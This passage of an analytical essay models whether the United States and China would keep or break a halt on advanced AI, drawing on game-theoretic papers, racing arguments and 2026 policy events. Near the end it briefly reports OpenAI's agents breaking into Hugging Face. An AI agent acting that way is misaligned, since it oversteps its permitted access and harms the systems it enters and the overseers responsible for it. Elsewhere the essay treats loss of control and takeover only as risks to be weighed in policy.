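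But retaliation is only part of the difference. In the nuclear formula, the state that waits gets 0 because its rival is waiting too. In the AI formula, the state that waits gets −qD because its rival is building. A state that was certain of a nuclear attack whatever it did would also have reason to strike first, however destructive the war. Secure arsenals prevent this by giving each side grounds to expect that the other will wait. (Nuclear winter, which could harm an attacker even if nobody retaliated, is a closer match for a catastrophe that spreads to everyone.)

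### The saviour premium

So far, both states have been equally likely to lose control. Tan then considers a state that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. If q₁ is the risk from its own system, q₂ is the risk from its rival's, and the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading over following becomes

(1 − q₁)V − I + (q₂ − q₁)D

The catastrophe affects the comparison again, but now it gives the state a reason to build. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a state puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, and D is 90, the premium is 9, which raises the advantage of leading from 7 to 16. If D is 900, the premium is 90. Even at D = 90, this state would want to go first with a system that had no value, to keep its rival's more dangerous one from being built.

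So the government that most fears a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race. Both governments can reason this way, although they can't both be right about whose system is safer. Tan's evidence that people think like this comes from companies. In Tan's reading, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their part in the race by their own commitment to safety. These statements may be sincere, but a company that wanted to race for other reasons would say the same thing.

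The premium can also be negative. If D is 90, a state that puts its own risk at 30% and its rival's at 20% can expect −21 from leading and −18 from following. It would rather let the rival go first, and its preference grows stronger as D rises. Few governments are likely to trust a rival's engineers more than their own, but the catastrophe drops out of the comparison only when the two risks are equal.

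Tan uses the same reasoning to predict that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race. If the disaster raises every government's estimate of D, D still cancels out, and the race speeds up where each government trusts itself more than its rival. Tan allows one exception, a disaster bad enough to make governments change the payoffs by law or treaty. But a disaster could also change q. A government that had just lost control of its own project would probably raise its estimate of q₁, which makes building less attractive in every version of the formula.

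### What changes if the rival keeps the halt

Tan explicitly assumes that the rival builds. Unlike the RAND model, Tan's describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default". The cancellation effect follows from that assumption, because any state that declines to lead becomes a follower, exposed to its rival's system.

A halt adds a third possibility, that nobody builds. A state that expects its rival to comply should compare the leader's payoff with 0. The catastrophe doesn't cancel out of this comparison, because it won't happen unless this state causes it. Building is then worthwhile only above the survival threshold, and when the follower gets nothing, that threshold is the same as the one in Tan's nuclear example. In the example with D at 90, a state facing a prize of 10 would keep the halt.

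Inside the suicide region, the two states are in a stag hunt, and each does what it expects the other to do. When D grows, the region expands to include larger prizes, for which a state would previously have broken a halt even if its rival was keeping it. Tan presents this expansion as a failure of deterrence, but it also means that a worse catastrophe makes a trusted halt hold against larger prizes.

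Tan comes close to this argument when discussing verification. If monitoring shows that a rival is technically far from deploying AGI, a state can ignore the competition and weigh benefits against drawbacks, even inside the suicide region. But Tan expects this stability to break down near the end of the race, when a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. This is a problem for a halt that begins at a trigger capability, because both states may be close to deploying by then.

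Tan also considers voluntary pauses ineffective because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a stag hunt, though, an agreement can work without changing the payoffs if it changes what each side expects the other to do, but it lasts only as long as those expectations do.

Even a state that is sure its rival will build may have some reason to hold back. Tan assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, with q = e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on research and λ is the speed of learning. But the comparison between leading and following assumes that the rival would deploy on the same date this state would have. If λ is 0.4 per year, the risk is 20% after four years and 13.5% after five. If this state's restraint let the rival spend a fifth year on research, following would be worth −12.2 at D = 90, still slightly worse than −11.2 for leading now. At D = 900, following would be worth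 −122 and leading −175. So D matters if a state can slow its rival by not pressing it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a similar effect can lead a state to pause alone.

### One inequality for both cases

A government deciding whether to break a halt rarely knows whether its rival will comply. Let p be the probability that the rival builds even if the government holds back, and K the government's loss if the rival wins safely. The inequality below combines Tan's comparison with the comparison for a halt that the rival keeps, and leaves out the investment cost. It does not appear in Tan or the other papers on AI races. It assumes that a state that defects always arrives first and that both states' systems carry the same risk, q.

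A state that builds can expect (1 − q)V − qD. A state that holds back gets 0 if its rival does the same. If the rival builds, the state loses K when the rival stays in control and D when it doesn't, so holding back is worth −p[(1 − q)K + qD]. Defection pays when building is worth more than holding back, which simplifies to

(1 − q)(V + pK) > (1 − p)qD

When p is 0, this reduces to the earlier condition for breaking a halt that the rival is certain to keep. When p is 1, the right side is 0 and the state builds unless loss of control is certain, which is Tan's result. When p is between 0 and 1, doubt about the rival weakens the halt in two ways. Holding back becomes more likely to end in defeat, which adds pK to the left side, and less likely to prevent the catastrophe, which shrinks the right side.

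The table shows how high q has to be to deter a state for which V and K are both 1.

| Chance that the rival builds (p) | Risk needed if D = 9 | Risk needed if D = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 16% |
| 1 | only certainty | only certainty |

A small chance that the rival will build weakens deterrence only slightly. At D = 9, a 20% chance raises the required risk from 10% to 14%. Going from 50% to 90% raises it far more. But a larger catastrophe makes deterrence easier at every p below 1. If D were 999, a 2% risk would deter a state that thought its rival 90% likely to build, because there would still be a 10% chance that its restraint averted an enormous loss. The catastrophe cancels out completely only when the state is certain that its rival will build.

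Fear of defeat, by contrast, raises the risk of losing control needed to deter a state. With D at 9 and p at 0.5, increasing K from 1 to 4 raises the required risk from 25% to 40%.

Assuming that the defector arrives first may overstate the case for defection. If each state is equally likely to win when both build, the required risk at D = 9 falls to 18% for p = 0.5 and to 53% for p = 0.9. The assumption of equal risks matters more. If a state's own risk is q₁ and its rival's is q₂, the term in D becomes (q₁ − pq₂)D, which is negative when pq₂ is greater than q₁. For a state that puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 30%, this happens when p is above one third. A larger D then gives the state more reason to build, as with the saviour premium.

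Two states' expectations can also be self-fulfilling. At D = 9 and a risk of 20%, each state holds back if it puts the chance of its rival building below about 38%. With the danger unchanged, both hold back if they put that chance at 30%, but both build if they put it at 45%, and each then takes the other's decision as proof that it was right to worry.

### Companies that choose their speed

The inequality describes a single choice and treats p as fixed, but in practice rivals watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any moment. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, wrote the paper after Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development enough for safety research and institutions to catch up.

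Each company chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that depends on how far capability exceeds safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each unit of a company's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate, β.

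If both companies pace, they advance together at speed g and never run any risk. To compare this with a race, Fudenberg and Koh condense the danger into an effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety line worth exactly as much as it is worth under the real, changing danger. There are three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing from the safety line is not.
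- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed in all circumstances is not.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current progress of each company and of safety, not on how that progress came about. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

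The lower cutoff is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing together instead of racing. Below it, both earn more from a race even after allowing for the danger, so they have no common interest in slowing down. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leading company gives up if it slows to the speed of safety on its own. Above it, a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never stops racing, because there is no danger until the rival overtakes it.

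That last result cannot occur in Tan's model, where a state that holds back leaves the danger unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down makes both companies safer for as long as it stays ahead. That benefit may still be too small to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle region, at an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a company starts slightly ahead of a rival that races throughout. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448.

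Greater danger therefore favours pacing in this model, and so does faster progress on safety. With g at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also favours pacing, or at least doesn't discourage it, because the worst dangers of a race come late. But none of these guarantees restraint. If the danger grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance capability.

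If capability is already far ahead of safety when the race starts, the companies keep racing even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to danger in the meantime. A halt triggered only at a high level of capability could face this problem, because existing systems would stay dangerous during the halt and stopping would remove less of the risk.

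The players in the model are companies, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. One difference probably makes states easier to restrain. In the model, a company loses only its future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider damage would pace more readily. Another difference makes states harder to restrain, and it probably matters more for a state that hopes for a decisive advantage. In the model, a company that pulls ahead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can respond, so cheating never brings the kind of victory that Tan and many advocates of racing have in mind.

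### Hidden progress and distrust

Companies gain no head start by cheating if they can see everything their rivals do. But AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a rival can see a new model. The new model starts to earn money and create danger only when the company deploys it. A company that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag's length. Its rival may start racing once it finds out, but by then it can't close the gap.

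Pacing is impossible at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and possible at every lag when it is at or above the upper cutoff. In between, if the danger can never rise above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive only if the lag is below a certain limit. With the example's discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.6, that limit is about 0.09 of the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.9 the limit is about 0.61, so pacing can survive nearly seven times as much secrecy when the race is more dangerous. Yet a joint race is also an equilibrium at every lag, however great the danger.

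Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI systems. The comparable problem for a halt between states is a secret project that inspectors discover only after it has gained a lead. A state with a security service has more ways than a company to delay discovery.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines how distrust might keep such companies from stopping. In the model, each company races until it stops for good, and learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Development is dangerous,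 but the danger ends once both companies stop.

If companies are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Each company would stop if its rival did, but a company that stops first falls behind and stays exposed to disaster until the rival notices. In the paper's main example, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 units of time. If the delay is shorter and each of the two companies is sure the other is rational, both eventually stop.

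Suppose each company fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the same example, with an average delay of two units of time, the formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race ending in disaster if each company puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and about 17%, the companies may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, a company can do better by stopping first, and the chance that two rational companies race forever falls as that estimate rises.

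These levels are very low, largely because the example assumes a high rate of disaster and patient companies. We can't infer from them how much Washington and Beijing would need to trust each other. But the pattern resembles that of the combined inequality. Distrust can outweigh a shared interest in survival, but it may take a great deal of it if the danger is severe and a rational rival would follow.

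Faster monitoring can help or hinder a halt. It encourages a company to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the harm to a company of racing on until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both companies wait for that, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, both companies stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium when the average delay falls below 2.3 units of time, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56. An inspection system that is better than nothing could therefore be worse than a slightly slower one, at least when the parties barely trust each other.

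Fudenberg and Koh also describe a variation in which advanced AI leaves a permanent background risk even after everyone stops. A uniformly higher risk then prolongs the race, because companies that already face a serious chance of ruin have less of a future to protect and are less deterred by a little extra danger. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect. Only the growth of the risk restrains the companies, because that is the part they can avoid by stopping. As in Tan's cancellation, a danger that a player faces whatever it does gives it no reason to hold back.

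### Costs that fall only on the builder

If a shared cost loses its force when the rival is likely to build, one remedy is to add a cost that falls only on the state that builds. With c for the expected size of that cost, defection pays when

(1 − q)(V + pK) > (1 − p)qD + c

Doubt about the rival doesn't shrink the private loss c, so a large enough c can deter a state that doesn't trust its rival. If V and K are 1, D is 9 and q is 20%, the shared danger alone deters a state that trusts its rival completely. If the state thinks its rival is 50% likely to build, c has to be at least 0.3 to deter it, and if it is certain that the rival will build, c has to be at least 1.6.

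Tan proposes that, before deploying AGI, the leader place money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond that it could not touch. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The leader has to forfeit the money before a disaster because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential catastrophe.

In Tan's formula, a liability of D is enough to close the suicide region, and a liability of 2D makes the leader wait as long as a planner who counted both states' losses. The formula charges the leader only if it loses control, while the escrow scheme charges it for any uncertified deployment. If the forfeit is certain, the amount needed to match the planner falls from 2D to 2qD, or from 180 to 36 when D is 90 and q is 20%.

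Either amount would be huge if D stands for a global catastrophe, and Tan concedes that no company or state could pay 2D. The scheme makes more sense for smaller disasters and for companies that answer to a regulator, but the United States and China have no regulator above them. Tan also acknowledges that a leader might accept the forfeit as a reasonable price for total dominance.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives part of the value of a safe AGI, being second is less frightening and being first is less attractive. At an equal split there is nothing to gain from leading, since only the leader pays for the investment. A smaller share is enough to close the suicide region:

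S = qD / (I + 2qD)

This comes to 39% in the earlier example if D is 9, and to 49% if D is 90. The follower would therefore have to receive almost as much as the leader. A treaty could promise this, but a state that had just gained a decisive advantage could break the treaty. A promise to share is more credible if both states have access to the system from the start, or if the winner's lead is too small to let it break that promise.

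Sabotage needs no regulator and doesn't depend on the winner's good faith. Fudenberg and Koh cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) and *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), which outline how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Losing data centres counts as a private loss in the inequality because only the state that breaks the halt loses them.

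The threat of sabotage is most useful where the danger from the AI system is too small to deter anyone. Suppose the value of winning (V) is 1, the damage from losing control (D) is 9, the chance of losing control (q) is only 5%, and the rival keeps the halt. Breaking the halt is then worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. If the rival has an even chance of wrecking the project before it is finished, the state does better to comply as long as it would lose more than 0.5, or half the value of winning, from a failed attempt. If the rival's chance is only one in five, that loss has to be more than 2. The ability to sabotage also makes keeping the halt less risky, because a state that can stop a rival's project has less to fear from the rival's cheating.

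But the saboteur has to find the project in time, which is hard if its progress is hidden. It also has to be willing to attack, even though damaging a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that Katzke and Futerman warn about, which would harm both sides. If a state doubts that its rival would take that risk, it will put c close to zero.

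## The case that losing to a rival is the greater danger

A government that isn't certain its rival will build may still break a halt if it thinks that losing to the rival would be worse than losing control of its own system, or much more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that influential political figures increasingly believe that a race for AGI is coming and that their country should try to win it, though the philosophers themselves disagree.

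They trace this belief to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that a state will have a decisive advantage over its competitors if it controls AGI and they don't, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other state is already racing for it or probably will.

### A familiar enemy and an unfamiliar danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. As part of his case, he infers China's hostility from the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the camps for Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. He admits that he doesn't know what the party intends and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but his argument needs only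 a substantial chance that this inference is right.

Defeat by a better-armed enemy is also easy to picture. Aschenbrenner gives the example of the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

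He also expects defeat to last. Past dictatorships ended because soldiers mutinied, people rebelled or rivals staged coups. A dictator with an obedient robotic army and police force would have little to fear from any of them. Many people consider loss of control the worst possible outcome partly because nobody could undo it. If nobody could undo defeat either, the gap between K (the loss if a rival wins safely) and D (the loss if control is lost) is much smaller.

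Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously. In his summary of the series, which Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* page reproduces, he calls controlling much smarter systems "an unsolved technical problem" but a solvable one, and warns that failure could be catastrophic. He thinks the United States might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. It could do so with a two-year lead, but probably wouldn't dare with a lead of two months. He therefore thinks a country should get ahead now so that it can slow down later. Once American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal in which it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits.

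He considers an earlier treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by building it first. Cold War arms control worked, he argues, because it left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since a state that rebuilt a few would have a huge advantage. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, an AI halt has the same weakness.

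This argument includes what a state would gain by cheating but omits the danger to that state. A state that expected to stay hidden could take its time, but one that expected inspectors to find its project would have to hurry, which Aschenbrenner himself thinks makes loss of control more likely. So better inspections might deter cheating both by making success less likely and by making the attempt more dangerous.

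*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous if it is long and states can't tell what their rivals can do or intend. A faster and more open race might shorten it. A halt starting at a trigger capability would keep both states in this period, perhaps for years, although with good inspections each would also learn more about the other than it would in a race. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable.

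The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how economic relations with China affect national security, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. They proposed long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies and a defence rating that would give the project priority for supplies. Neither measure would help anyone keep control of the resulting AGI. The commissioners explained at length why they distrust China. They believe it wants to replace the United States as the leading global power, and that hardly anyone could now dissuade Xi Jinping from risking a catastrophic war.

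In May 2025, Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, in the New York Times podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. "I don't know", Vance answered. If the United States paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

### Fear of defeat and discounting

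Two officials can choose to race for different reasons. One may think that defeat would be terrible (a large K), which is mostly a judgement about values. The other may be discounting the risk of losing control, giving it less weight than their own estimate of its probability and cost would warrant.

In the following example, winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −9. All three officials put the risk of losing control at 20%. The last two columns are based on the inequality that combines K with p, the chance that the rival builds even if one's own side does not.

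| Official | K | Risk used in the decision | Decision if p is 20% | Decision if p is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears defeat mildly | 1 | 20% | Keeps the halt | Keeps the halt |
| Fears defeat greatly | 6 | 20% | Breaks the halt | Keeps the halt |
| Discounts the risk | 1 | 5% | Breaks the halt | Breaks the halt |

If inspectors could prove that the rival was complying, the second official would keep the halt, because a rival that isn't building can't win. The third would still break it, so verification addresses fear of defeat but does little about discounting.

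Vance's answer sounds more like the second official's. He worried that China would carry on while the United States stopped, but he didn't deny the danger or claim that engineers had it under control. A halt that China visibly kept would address that worry. But this was one unprepared answer in a long interview, and he may not have thought through what he would do if China did stop.

K depends on what a victorious rival could do as well as on values. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not make a reliable disarming strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power, or provide a perfect defence against its missiles. If so, the loser of the race could still deter an invasion, and defeat would be less complete than Aschenbrenner expects. Whether life under a dominant China would be better than no life at all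 is a question of values, which evidence about submarines or missiles can't settle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but set this aside in their main argument.

Leaders may not see it that way. For a ruling party, losing power for good might be about as bad as anything that could happen. Suppose a government considers defeat as bad as loss of control and cares about nothing else. Under the inequality, it then builds if p is greater than q, the risk of losing control, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. Such a government isn't discounting anything, though it may be reckless about the rest of the world.

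An official who sincerely believes the risk is 2% isn't making a mistake. It's reasonable to lower an estimate because the danger is speculative and engineers may find a solution. But it would be a mistake to then give the lower figure less weight because the danger is speculative, since that counts the same doubt twice.

### Why officials might discount the risk

To show that an official is discounting the risk, we would need to know the official's estimate of it and then see a decision that doesn't fit that estimate. American officials' public statements about racing rarely include one. A wargame in which players gave their estimates before each decision would be a better test than an interview. Interviews can show how officials reason, and there is some evidence that they reason differently about rivals than about technology.

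Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that had proposed the Manhattan-style project, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time with how advanced it was, and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to report it. Asked about losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront.

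So Kuiken planned for the worst from China and left the control problem for later. In preferring an American AGI, he also assumed that Americans would control it. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, wasn't troubled by the lack of regulation. He said he would be more concerned if the United States were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

This asymmetry can reverse the decision. Suppose an official has the mild fear of defeat in the table, and their best guess is 20% for both the risk of losing control and the chance that the rival builds (p). The inequality then favours keeping the halt. If the official plans for the worst about the rival and raises p to 50%, it favours breaking the halt. If the official is equally cautious about the technology and also raises the risk of losing control to 40%, it favours keeping the halt again.

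States have good reason to plan for the worst when a rival hides its progress, but an AI system can also have dangerous flaws that tests miss. Someone who prepares for Chinese progress without proof of it has no obvious reason to wait for proof that a system will escape control before preparing for that too.

This is still weak evidence of discounting. Axios edited and condensed the interview, and two commissioners don't speak for the government. Kuiken may have thought the risk was small. Aschenbrenner also wants to assume an all-out Chinese effort, but he takes loss of control seriously enough to plan for delays during a race.

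Divided responsibility might be another reason governments discount the risk of losing control of AI, though this is a conjecture. If one agency is responsible for China and another for AI accidents, each may focus mostly on its own danger, and nobody may have to compare the two. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a plausible example. Its mandate is China, and it held six hearings in 2024 on subjects such as emerging technologies, consumer products and stockpiling, none of them mainly about controlling AI. Given that focus, it isn't surprising that the commission recommended a race. But this explains only one recommendation, and a president who hears from several agencies could still weigh both dangers properly.

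Short terms of office are an even more doubtful explanation. A politician who expects to leave office in two years might care less about a catastrophe that could come in ten, but defeat by China could also come in ten years, so the politician would discount both dangers. A short horizon would favour racing only if the benefits of racing, such as contracts, growth and a reputation for toughness, came sooner than the dangers. If politicians expected loss of control within their own term, a short horizon wouldn't lead them to discount it.

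AI Frontiers argues that a secret military project would prevent the open research and wide collaboration needed to solve the control problem, which is a reason to expect a higher risk of losing control. It is less clear whether the project's leaders would also underestimate or ignore that risk. They would hear from fewer outside critics, but they would also see test results and failure reports that the public would not.

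### What governments said and did in 2026

American and Chinese officials now describe AI as a shared danger. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements of their September dialogue and incident channel. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

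Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", which he uses to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't show that the two governments have begun to discuss systems much smarter than humans. Neither announcement mentioned loss of control.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came a little closer to acknowledging loss of control as a shared problem. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the next Trump–Xi meeting, planned for Shenzhen later that month, would advance the dialogue, but that the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences and would go on competing.

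Trump's own position in September was less cautious. He agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His words and actions show that he put competition first, but we can't tell from them whether he discounts the risk of losing control, thinks it is low, or is very afraid of losing to China.

China's public statements also don't show whether Beijing would accept a serious risk of losing control of an AI system rather than let the United States get ahead. In July 2024 the Communist Party published a document that Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, called the clearest sign yet that concerns about AI safety had reached its top leaders. When Xi met Joe Biden that November, he treated AI as a global challenge like climate change and reportedly called for more dialogue and cooperation. These statements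 suggest that Chinese leaders know about the danger, but leaders also benefit from sounding responsible.

The incident channel could still make a difference. If a government reported a serious failure in one of its own systems, its rival might raise its estimate of the risk, and might also take the report as a sign of honesty. But a state that feared defeat would have a reason to hide the failure, since the report could reveal how advanced its systems were.

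### Whether racing is a good defence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the racers' assumptions but argue that racing is still against a state's interest. They first argue that engineers can't remove all the risks by making AI systems do what their developers intend. This would prevent a misaligned AI from taking over, but someone could still use an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could also together cause society to collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to AI as they came to rely on it. Preventing these outcomes takes new laws, institutions and agreements, and a race leaves little time to create them.

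Racing also leaves less time for the engineering. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a system proves unsafe. Aschenbrenner would reply that a leader can stop if its lead is big enough. But the lead may be hard to keep, since a stolen model could wipe it out. In 2025, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies were generally thought to have reached the second or third of five levels of security, of which only the highest would protect them against a determined attack by a major state. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could steal American models and algorithms.

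Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case by changing a payoff table in steps. The first column below shows the payoffs as they think racers see them, which form a prisoner's dilemma. The second lowers the payoff of a mutual race to account for the catastrophic risks. The third also accounts for their doubts that winning would bring complete dominance. All payoffs are for one country.

| | Racers' view | With catastrophic risks | With doubts about dominance |
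|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. That is true only if "best" rules out ties. In the last column, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. So a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

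The table probably understates their case. They reduce the payoff of a mutual race because of the catastrophic risks, but they don't reduce the payoff of racing alone. A state that races alone can also lose control or provoke a war. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3, the game would be a stag hunt, and a country would hold back if it thought its rival less than 50% likely to race. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but this change would alter the order. They also claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own, and counting those would likewise make mutual restraint better than racing alone.

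Their best reply to the national-security position concerns p, the probability that the rival builds *if one's own side holds back*. Evidence that China speeds up while the United States is racing doesn't show how high p is, because China may be responding to the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races convinces its rival that it must race too, while a state that holds back can use deterrence and offers of cooperation to keep the rival from racing. A government that assumes its rival will race may therefore make that more likely. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

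In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a race had begun. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models. They also cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments showed that it was racing for AGI. That is evidence against treating p as close to 100%, but only for that time. It also doesn't help a government that has good reason to think its rival will build AGI regardless of what the government does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race in that case, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

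A state can also make defeat less dangerous without trying to win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller, proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The paper doesn't propose this as a way to support a halt, and the strategy wouldn't restrict the pace of AI development, but it would reduce K if it worked. The official in the first table who greatly fears defeat breaks the halt when K is 6 and the rival is 20% likely to build. If better defences reduced K to 3, the same official would keep the halt. Reducing K would be harder if a lead of a few months let the winner overwhelm every defence, as Aschenbrenner fears.

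## Whether owners believe they can control the system

The risk of losing control deters a government only to the extent that it expects a loss from the system it is about to build. Models of AI races usually give that loss a single value, D, and the case for a high D is based on very strong systems. Tan defines D as the cost of losing control of an AI that far surpasses people in every economically relevant field, with outcomes ranging from economic upheaval to extinction. But a halt that begins at a trigger capability may stop development well before that point. A state deciding whether to break the halt would be considering the next system, which might be only slightly stronger than the last.

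OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability is a possible trigger. A model reaches this "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model later that month, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra was the first Critical model and the most capable that OpenAI had broadly deployed. OpenAI therefore judged that a model in its most dangerous category was safe enough to sell.

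### A likely small loss and an unlikely vast one

Suppose winning is worth 1 and the rival is certain to keep the halt. One state thinks there is a 50% chance that the next system will cause an incident with a loss of 0.2. It would clean up afterwards and keep the system, so it would still win. Another state sees only a 2% chance of losing control, but expects that to bring a loss of 99 and end the project.

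| | Expects a bounded incident | Fears a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control | 50% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | 0.2 | 99 |
| Expected loss (the offset) | 0.10 | 1.98 |
| Payoff of breaking the halt | 0.90 | −1.00 |

The first state breaks the halt and the second keeps it, although the first state's estimate of the probability of losing control is 25 times the second's. Even if the first state were certain of an incident, it would lose only 0.2 of a prize worth 1.

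The known costs of the 2026 incidents look more like those in the first column. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also estimated, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its new preventive monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Such costs matter to a company, but a government hoping for a decisive military advantage would probably pay them without much hesitation.

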